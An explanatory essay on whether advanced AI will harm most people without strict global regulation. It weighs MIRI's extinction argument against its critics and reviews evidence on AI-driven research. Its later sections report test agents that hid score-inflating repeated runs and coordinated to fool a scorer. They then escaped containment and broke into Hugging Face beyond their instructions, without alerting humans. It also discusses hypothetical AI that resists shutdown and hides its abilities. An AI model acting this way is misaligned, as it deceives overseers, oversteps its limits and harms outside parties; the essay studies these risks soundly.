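# Is advanced AI likely to harm most people without strict global regulation?

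## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing, planning or proving a theorem. The leading systems are general-purpose models trained on enormous amounts of text and other data. A single model can write programs, answer medical questions and carry out long jobs on a computer by itself. Several companies that build these systems openly aim to surpass human abilities in every area. Some researchers and campaigners argue that, unless governments agree on strict international limits, such AI will almost certainly leave most people dead, poorer or powerless.

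The claim can mean several different things, though people argue for and against it as if it were a single proposition. "Advanced AI", "most people", "harm" and "strict global regulation" each have several meanings, and "almost certainly" refers to a probability that is easy to mistake for two others.

### The systems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). There is still no agreed way to measure AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives several definitions, including one common in expert surveys, AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google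 DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Two people who both expect "AGI by 2030" may therefore be expecting quite different systems.

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive abilities, including science, strategy and persuasion. Genewein and colleagues require such a system to reliably beat a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less. "Advanced AI" covers AGI, superintelligence and any system close enough to them to transform work, science or security. People often talk past one another because the term is so broad. The arguments about extinction concern superintelligence, while the arguments about wages depend only on AGI or something less capable.

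The usual explanation of how one leads to the other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. Even without it, the inputs to AI have grown fast. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors (1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment, 3 for more efficient algorithms) and conclude that the effective computing power behind AI grows roughly tenfold a year. They add that the present approach might equally reach its limits by the end of the decade.

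AI in late 2026 is already superhuman at some tasks. Genewein and colleagues list feats that include a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. AI also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and it found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Success in all these cases is fairly easy to check. AI has a weaker record on open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers flatly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced.

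Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or steer AI systems. Neither is the same as harm. Operators may notice a misaligned system and switch it off before it does much damage, and a dictator could use a perfectly obedient one to do a great deal of damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and separately a "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for so many decisions.

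### Most people, and worse off than what?

In this dispute, "the average person" means the median person alive today, worldwide. The arithmetic mean would be misleading because a few very rich people can raise it. The richest tenth of the world's adults receive 53% of all income and the poorest half receive 8%, according to the World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality* (2026). If advanced AI doubled the incomes of that richest tenth and halved everyone else's, mean income would rise by about 30%, even though nine in ten adults would have lost half their income.

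One country cannot represent the world either. The average adult in North America and Oceania owns more than sixteen times as much as the average adult in sub-Saharan Africa. Bengio and colleagues found that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The median person worldwide could therefore gain even if many American accountants were laid off, and poorer countries that depend on selling services to America could lose out during an American boom.

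"Harm" is harder to define, because it needs a baseline to compare the outcome with. Suppose a woman in the poorer half of the world has an income of 100 today. Incomes in that half have grown by 1.8% a year since 1980, according to the World Inequality Report's figures. At that rate, her income would reach about 143 in twenty years without advanced AI. Suppose it reaches 130 with unregulated AI, and would have reached 170 with well-regulated AI. She is then 30% richer than today, but about 9% poorer than she would have been without advanced AI and nearly a quarter poorer than with good regulation. People could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether AI had harmed her.

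The rising trend matters here because the typical person would lose something even if conditions merely stopped improving. Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* puts the average consumption of the world's top tenth at about 40 times that of the bottom half in 2000 and 18 times in 2025, so the typical person has been catching up.

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as harm. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) describes three accounts, on which a person is harmed by being worse off than before, worse off than she would otherwise have been, or simply badly off. The second is the most popular, but it implies that Robin is harmed if Batman plans to give him a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, even though Robin has only failed to receive a present. Unruh proposes instead that people suffer harm if they are badly off or if their well-being is lower than it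 was. On this account, the woman with 130 instead of 170 suffers no new harm, but she may well be in a harmed state, because 130 can still be a very low income.

In another of Unruh's cases, Al breaks Tim's nose, but someone else would have broken it if Al had not. If we measure harm by comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened, Tim suffers no harm, which is absurd. A race between AI developers raises the same problem. If one company's system ruins people whom a competitor's system would have ruined a month later, removing only the first company would leave them no better off. A sensible baseline therefore has to be a world in which all the developers are restrained, which is also one reason campaigners want global rules.

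Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases of harm there is no fact about whether the victim would otherwise have been better off. If that is true of everyday injuries, it applies even more strongly to how people would have fared in 2046 without advanced AI. The formal model in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) makes the choice of baseline explicit. It scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and measures harm against a "default" utility, also between 0 and 1. The model doesn't determine this default, so whoever uses it has to choose one and defend it.

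For the claim about regulation, the most useful baselines are life today and the current trend. Using the regulated world as the baseline would make the argument circular, because nobody in that world could be worse off than the baseline, so regulation would prevent all harm by definition. The choice of baseline matters mainly for claims about poverty and power, since early death leaves people worse off on almost any baseline. The harm also has to be harm overall. Unruh notes that a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring a decisive goal has suffered something bad but may still be better off overall. If every scam call counted, "AI will harm most people" would be close to trivially true.

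### How strict and how global

Strict global regulation means binding, verified and enforced international limits on developing the most capable AI, covering at least every country able to build it. Voluntary safety tests would not qualify, nor would a tough law in one country. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026), Andrea Miotti calls for an international ban and considers anything less inadequate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, wants governments at least to prepare an "off-switch". According to its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, this involves tracking the relevant hardware, restricting advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and setting up a chain of command that could halt it.

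Because this definition is so strict, "without strict global regulation" covers both a world with no rules at all and one with demanding national laws, liability for developers and a partial agreement between the largest powers. The probability of harm is therefore an average across all such worlds, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose there is a 75% chance of a loosely governed world, where harm is 95% likely, and a 25% chance of a better-governed one, where harm is 50% likely. The overall probability of harm is then about 84%, which is short of near-certainty. Anyone who claims that harm is nearly certain must believe either that intermediate measures would barely help or that governments are very unlikely to adopt them.

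### A conditional probability

Let H stand for the event that most people end up worse off overall, and R for the event that governments adopt strict global regulation in time. The claim is then

P(H | not R) > 0.9,

or in words, the probability of harm, given no strict global regulation, is above 90%. MIRI provides a real example. Its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction, in the absence of an aggressive policy response in the near term, at MIRI's figure of "upward of 90%".

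The figure that people more often ask each other for is the overall chance of disaster, or "p(doom)" in the slang of the field. It mixes both cases, each weighted by its likelihood:

P(H) = P(H | not R) × P(not R) + P(H | R) × P(R).

The effect of regulation is a third quantity, P(H | not R) − P(H | R). The table shows how much the three quantities can differ, assuming strict regulation has a 50% chance of happening.

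| Harm without regulation | Harm with regulation | Effect of regulation | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

If the probability of harm is 0.5 without regulation and 0.2 with it, harm is far from certain, but regulation removes three fifths of the risk. If both probabilities are 0.95, harm is nearly certain and regulation is useless. Near-certain harm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the case for strict limits, which also needs the premise that the limits would work. The last row shows why p(doom) is a poor guide to what people think, because someone who answers "about fifty-fifty" may be fully convinced that an unregulated race is fatal. A reader commenting on Isaac's *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise complained that the number is not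 conditioned on anything people do about the risk.

Small changes in wording can change these numbers a lot. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) also states its view with another condition: extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. To get the probability of extinction without regulation, one must multiply the probability that superintelligence would be fatal by the chance that somebody builds it. If those are 0.95 and 0.9, the product is about 0.86, already below the threshold. The estimates also depend on the time frame. The same MIRI page quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion a risk of more than 50% with no date.

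Combining several kinds of harm, by contrast, raises the estimate. Someone who gives death a probability of 0.3, impoverishment 0.5 and loss of political power 0.5, and treats them as independent, gets a probability of about 0.83 that at least one of them happens. The harms are surely not independent, so this figure is rough, but it explains how a person can be very worried without much confidence in any single disaster scenario.

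The policy question is how likely harm would be if governments imposed strict limits on the world as it stands. P(H | R) could differ from that probability, because governments might agree on strict limits only after a frightening accident. The worlds with regulation would then be unusually dangerous ones, and P(H | R) would make regulation look less effective than it is.

### The main positions

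MIRI holds the near-certain extinction view because it thinks superintelligence would very probably have the wrong goals and people could not survive its pursuit of them. Hinton worries about extinction too, but he also considers impoverishment probable. NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Predicts Surge In Unemployment* reports his prediction that the rich will use AI to replace workers and that most people will end up poorer. Kapoor and colleagues consider the risks serious but manageable through many overlapping defences and, above all, resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Another position is deep uncertainty, in which people do not know or cannot agree on the right model of events or the probabilities in it. Genewein and colleagues come close to this position when they warn that the median forecast of AI progress may be of little use for decisions. Persuasion's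 *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), a reply to Miotti, argues that AI will probably be a net benefit under ordinary regulation, because the AI that could design a deadly virus could also design the vaccine.

These views differ in more than how pessimistic they are, and people on opposing sides sometimes agree in surprising ways. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics share the premise that superintelligence, once it exists, will overcome the slow human institutions that have limited every earlier technology.

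## Why do some people think superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal?

The best-known case for near-certain extinction comes from MIRI. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for the general public, and MIRI's essay *The Problem* makes much the same argument more briefly. In both, extinction happens without malice on anyone's part. Companies build machines that are far better than people at getting things done, the machines turn out to pursue something nobody wanted, and people die because they are in the way.

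Yudkowsky had reached this conclusion well before the book. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky posted on April 1, 2022, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The reason he gave was that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (how to prevent misalignment) or even try very hard.

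MIRI puts the chance of extinction above 90%, assuming no aggressive policy response and methods much like today's. Its prediction of catastrophe applies to smarter-than-human AI developed this decade. MIRI expects that ways to build safe superintelligence exist in principle, but that finding them could take several generations of researchers. It doesn't calculate the 90% from probabilities for the separate steps of its argument, so readers who want to check the figure have to judge how strong each step is and how strong it would need to be to support the figure.

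### No ceiling at the human level

MIRI first claims that there is no special barrier to intelligence at the level of the best human minds. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The birth canal limited the size of the human brain, but a company can give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. The program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from no knowledge of the board game Go to beating any human player.

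The mathematical proofs of 2026 add to an already strong case that machines can surpass people. The rest of the argument depends partly on how fast they would do so in all areas, because slow progress would give people time to find and correct mistakes. MIRI expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence, partly through recursive self-improvement.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against that expectation in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, the number of researchers needed to keep doubling the density of computer chips has risen about eighteenfold since the early 1970s. A process also cannot run faster than its slowest part allows, physical resources run out, and large increases in computing power have often produced only modest increases in ability. Thorstad concludes that sustained,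 accelerating self-improvement is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not supplied the evidence for it.

The disagreement depends on whether AI speeds up research by more than research gets harder, because progress accelerates only if it does. In a simple model, each generation of AI makes research *s* times faster, while the next improvement is *d* times harder to find, so each generation takes *d*/*s* times as long as the one before. Suppose the first generation takes twelve months and *s* is 2. If *d* is 1, the generations take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and the whole infinite series fits into two years. If *d* is 2, every generation takes twelve months and nothing accelerates. If *d* is 3, progress slows down even though AI does more and more of the work.

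AI laboratories now report that AI is speeding up their own work considerably. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic also regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

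These companies are describing their own products, so the outside assessment by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, is stronger evidence. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) However, outsiders cannot verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent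 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's staff also told METR that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks could explain why progress has only doubled. If half the work on a new model became twelve times faster and the other half didn't change, the whole would speed up by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8. Even if the first half took no time, the factor could not exceed 2. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, draws a more alarming conclusion from the same gap. Because research has steep diminishing returns and AI speeds up only the research part of the process, a doubling of overall progress means that AI has already sped up that part by much more than double. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

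Tests in which AI has to do a whole piece of research have had different results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, mostly by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still fell short of the human result, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

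In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, scoring one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering unaided, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak tests, and they answered criticism by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. But a run with a second model on one of the papers failed in nearly all the same ways.

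Models have improved since, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the newest ones met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when it tried them on its own everyday work. The later figures in an update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* are similarly uneven. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 13% in March, but their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves a model to users.

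The two bodies of evidence are broadly consistent. AI has become very good at executing research but remains poor at deciding what to try and when to give up. Anthropic accepts this but argues that most progress in AI is incremental, so automating the execution is enough for compounding acceleration even if AI never acquires good judgement. That may be right, and the METR results support it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute considers it uncertain how far and how fast automation will go, and its *Technical primer* gives reasons why progress might slow down as well as speed up. One year of doubled progress at one company shows that AI has so far outpaced the growing difficulty of research, but not that it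 will keep doing so all the way to superintelligence.

MIRI's argument doesn't depend entirely on self-improvement. If self-improvement stalls, ordinary investment could still produce superintelligence a decade or two later. But by then developers would have seen many intermediate systems, which would weaken the claim that they get only one chance.

### From skill to stubborn goals

MIRI thinks a superintelligence would pursue goals, even though a very capable system could in theory just answer questions. It argues that solving long problems in an unpredictable world is nearly the same thing as pursuing a goal. It compares such a system to Stockfish, a chess program that has no feelings about winning but looks for another way to win whatever its opponent does. An AI system that could run a large engineering project would need the same persistence, and companies are trying to build such systems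 because customers will pay for them.

A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if nobody switches it off, nobody changes the goal, and it controls more resources. So a tenacious system would have reason to resist correction and gather power, even if nobody had trained it to seek power.

The agents that wrote Kirgis and colleagues' failed papers stopped with more than half of their budget unspent, although the work did not meet the agents' own standard. MIRI could say that it predicts this, because the agents were bad at long research for lack of persistence, and developers will now train persistence into them. But the agents wrote code, repaired broken machines and ran experiments at a professional level without that persistence, so a great deal of useful skill evidently doesn't require much of it.

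Working persistently at a task is also different from having a lasting goal for the world. A system that works to finish a bridge design by Friday, within a budget and subject to its client's approval, would gain little from world domination. It has an incentive to avoid shutdown only while the task lasts, and its instructions may even include shutting down. MIRI's argument depends on systems having goals so open-ended that more power is always useful. Commercial pressure pushes developers toward such systems, since one that can run a company for years is worth more than one that designs a bridge. But developers have some choice about which kind they build, so this pressure doesn't prove that they will build the open-ended kind.

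### Why the goals would be wrong

Most of the disagreement is about this step. MIRI starts from the claim that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody writes a goal into the system or can read one from it afterwards. Developers therefore face two problems, which researchers call outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a target that captures what people want. Inner alignment means getting the system to pursue that target and not something that merely correlated with it during training. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem.

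The main illustration is evolution. Natural selection selected only for passing on genes, and it produced creatures who love sugar and fat. Those tastes tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. In the same way, MIRI argues, training on human approval will produce a system that pursues some proxy for approval, and pursuing that proxy will no longer give people what they want once the system is powerful enough to change its circumstances. Developers would normally fix such faults by trial and error, but with a superintelligence they might not get a second try.

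In a September 2025 review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that the comparison with evolution leaves out the advantages developers have. They can observe a system in a vast range of situations, including ones they design to make it fail, and correct its behaviour in fine detail. Evolution had no foresight or intention to produce particular values. MacAskill also denied that imperfect alignment must lead to catastrophe, since a system with slightly wrong aims might be cautious, easily satisfied or willing to bargain.

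Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writings and complained that some of its premises are never fully explained. The premise that most needs explaining is that there is only one critical attempt. If AI improves in small steps, developers will meet systems that are not quite dangerous and can learn from them. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier that the argument doesn't require a sudden leap, because even with gradual progress, at some point a system becomes able to overpower humanity, and no earlier test reproduces that situation. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether a candidate will abuse high office by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching.

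This reply has force, but only up to a point. If bad behaviour in tests raises the probability that a system has the wrong goals, good behaviour must lower it. Suppose someone starts out 95% sure that a system has the wrong goals and assumes that a well-aligned system would always pass a certain test. If a misaligned system would pass 90% of the time, because it is clever enough to fake good behaviour, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 94.5%. If a misaligned system would pass only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate to about 85%. Tests are therefore more informative about systems too weak to deceive than about the more capable systems that matter most. MIRI and its critics disagree about how much good results on weaker systems reveal about stronger ones, and no settled theory resolves the disagreement.

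The tests of AI research contain evidence on both sides. In Epoch AI's experiment, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by luck. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores, and their write-ups barely mentioned it or left it out. Kirgis and colleagues looked for the same kind of cheating and found no significant cases. Their agents began with attractive claims but abandoned them when the data didn't support them. Cheating like that in Epoch AI's experiment, along with the more serious incidents with deployed systems, shows that present methods don't reliably instil honesty, but not that a system trained this way will end up with aims whose pursuit kills people.

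Many people at AI laboratories hope that AI will solve the alignment problem itself. Anthropic had a team of AI agents work on an open question about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents recovered 97% for about $18,000. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. MIRI regards the approach as unsound because it means trusting unaligned systems with the hardest part of the work. OpenAI is pursuing the approach but concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement with aligned systems.

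### Why wrong goals would kill people

MIRI argues that a misaligned superintelligence would have both a reason to wipe people out and the ability to do it. People need air, water, food and sunlight, and the system could use that matter and energy for other purposes. People could also build a rival superintelligence. Even if the system didn't see them as a threat, its factories might heat or poison the planet, with no more regard for people than a building crew has for the crabgrass on its site.

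MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as at least as capable as a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, and so do nearly two hundred years' worth of thinking in a week. MIRI admits that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, since experiments take time. But it argues that fast thinkers would plan more carefully, simulate more, and prefer to work with tiny machines or engineered microbes, because experiments with them are quick.

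Such a system would probably win a war against humanity if it existed and acted alone. The argument relies heavily on the assumptions that it wouldn't face similarly strong AI systems that people had managed to align, or at least to set against it, and that it would pull far ahead of humans before anyone noticed. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to hide its abilities until it could strike decisively. That would make both assumptions true, but it presupposes that none of its weaker predecessors had revealed the danger.

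The case that a superintelligence would have a motive to kill people is weaker than the case that it would be able to. MIRI argues that most possible goals would be very bad for us. If we count all conceivable goals, this is probably true, but training does not choose among them at random. It favours goals that produce helpful behaviour across millions of examples of human writing and feedback, and these may be much closer to human concerns. A superintelligence that cared even slightly about people could keep them alive with a small share of its resources, since it would have far more than eight billion people need. MIRI responds to such hopes by pointing to what happened to surplus horses after the car was invented, but it accepts that some horses survived because people were fond of them. The argument therefore depends on how much training would lead a superintelligence to care about people.

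Reviewers who take the danger seriously often start to disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares at about this point. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who favour a moderate, cautious approach that keeps them on speaking terms with government and industry. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) agrees with much of the essay and strongly supports an off-switch, but somewhat disagrees with a long halt.

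### Multiplying the steps

MIRI's argument consists of five claims: somebody builds superintelligence, it pursues long-range goals, those goals are wrong, it has reason to eliminate people, and it is able to. If the claims are independent and each has a 90% probability, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For the combined probability to exceed 90%, each claim would need a probability of about 98%. A person can therefore find every claim very convincing without being nearly certain of the conclusion.

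Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to assign numbers this way. Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated the probability of each of six premises about events before 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI that plans and acts strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
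| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. He and MIRI disagree chiefly about the two premises he puts at 40%, yet raising both to 95% brings the product only to about 29%. Also assuming that developers build such systems raises it to about 56%. Most of the remaining gap to 90% comes from the premise about power-seeking and great damage. Carlsmith's 65% for that premise sounds quite pessimistic, but even certainty about it would bring the product only to about 86%. The comparison is imperfect, because Carlsmith's systems need not be superintelligent and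 his deadline is 2070, but it shows that a near-certain conclusion requires near-certainty about every premise.

Yudkowsky has long objected to calculations of this type. He calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. People split an event into many stages, give each a moderate probability and multiply these to get a reassuringly small number, without considering how likely each later stage is once the earlier ones have happened. If alignment turns out to be very hard, for example, warning signs will probably be misleading and defences will probably fail.

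He is right that the steps are correlated, so one has to multiply conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith tried to do. But correlation can raise the result only so far. If each of the five claims has a probability of 90% and they are independent, the probability that all five are true is 59%. Suppose instead that there is an 82% chance that the problem is hard all round, so that each claim has a probability of 99%, and an 18% chance that it is easier, so that each has a probability of 50%. Each claim still has an overall probability of about 90%, but the probability of all five rises to 79%. With perfect correlation it would reach 90%, which is the limit because a conjunction can never be more probable than its least probable part. Anyone who gives the conclusion a probability above 90% must therefore give every step a probability above 90%, whatever the correlations.

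The other reply is that disaster could happen in many ways. MIRI points out that a superintelligence could prepare several ways of taking over at once and would need only one to work. Soares argued more broadly in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that survival, rather than disaster, requires several things to go right: researchers must solve the technical problem, the right people within the organisation must be able to act on the solution, and the world must be in a state that allows the solution to help.

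Extra routes to disaster raise its probability. If three independent routes each have a 59% chance of leading to disaster, there is a 93% chance that at least one does. Routes that share earlier steps are not independent. Ten different ways of defeating humanity make it almost certain that the system could do so, but all ten require a superintelligence with lasting, wrong goals and a reason to defeat humanity. If the other four claims are independent and each is 90% likely, the overall probability is 66% even if the system is certain to have the ability.

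The many-routes reply works better when several developers each build a superintelligence. If each system had an independent 30% chance of being fatally misaligned, the chance that at least one of seven would be is about 92%. But treating that figure as the chance of extinction requires two debatable assumptions. The first is that the failures are independent, although laboratories copy each other's methods and might share a solution as easily as a mistake. The second is that one misaligned system would be enough to cause extinction, even if the other six were well aligned.

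### What near-certainty would require

A claim that the probability is above 90% leaves less than ten percentage points for all the ways the argument could fail, including those nobody has thought of. If the chances of failure at the five steps add up to less than 10%, the claim holds however the steps are correlated. This standard is demanding but clear, and readers can use it to identify what evidence would help.

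To justify near-certainty, someone would have to show that methods like today's produce fatal goals almost every time, not just imperfect ones. This might take a tested theory of how training shapes goals, or a long series of experiments in which misalignment gets worse as systems grow more capable and resists every attempt to remove it. They would also have to rule out the milder failures that MacAskill describes, in which a system has somewhat wrong aims and people live with the consequences. They would have to show that developers learn too little from weaker systems to matter, which is harder to believe if progress comes in small steps than if self-improvement runs away. And they would need good reason to think that neither rival AI systems nor any policy short of an aggressive one would change the outcome.

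Current evidence supports parts of this argument. AI has surpassed people in some difficult fields, it is speeding up its own development in at least one leading company, and its developers admit that they can't yet guarantee what goals a much more capable system would pursue. This is enough to conclude that there is a serious risk of extinction, but it is consistent with a very wide range of estimates. In 2023, Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe somewhere between 10% and 90%.

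## What do present AI systems show about loss of control and misuse?

Leike's range of 10% to 90% is so wide partly because nobody has observed a superintelligence. The nearest evidence is the behaviour of today's AI agents, which are models that work on a computer by themselves for hours or days. In July 2026, some of them broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked another company. Misuse, in which people deliberately do harm with AI that obeys them, is a separate danger that could still cause disaster even if researchers solved the alignment problem.

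### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was an internal research model, not intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use that particular flaw to reach a hidden piece of data, the "flag", and submit it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep each one isolated from the internet and from the others. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do.

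Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages through a shared service that supplied software packages. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

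Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from using these flags because, according to the reasoning they wrote out before acting, an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore divided up the work of fooling the scorer. One of them handed out assignments, and others volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to try to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read their records, so the flags they had already calculated would have earned them full marks.

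The agents did almost no direct harm to ordinary people. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models.

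### Misaligned agents or careless people?

Some experts blamed OpenAI rather than its models. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that people chose to switch off the safeguards and the system followed its instructions. Kyle Ryan, who works at a security start-up, called the attack "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense" in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* (2026). The attack used old techniques and was easy to detect, but nobody at Hugging Face reacted to the alarm in time.

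OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, they discovered that agents had taken control of the package service. They closed the holes they knew of and resumed testing two days later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until July 20.

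These comments date from July, before METR's findings, and Cools's claim that the system followed its instructions has not held up. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. A few agents showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it regarded this as manipulating a real person.

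In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers the agents "rogue" in the sense that they went far beyond what OpenAI intended, without having developed malicious goals of their own. They tried to get out because they were misaligned, and carelessness allowed them to succeed. That carelessness is hardly reassuring, because the danger of going without strict regulation depends partly on how companies behave when they are in a hurry. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security controls.

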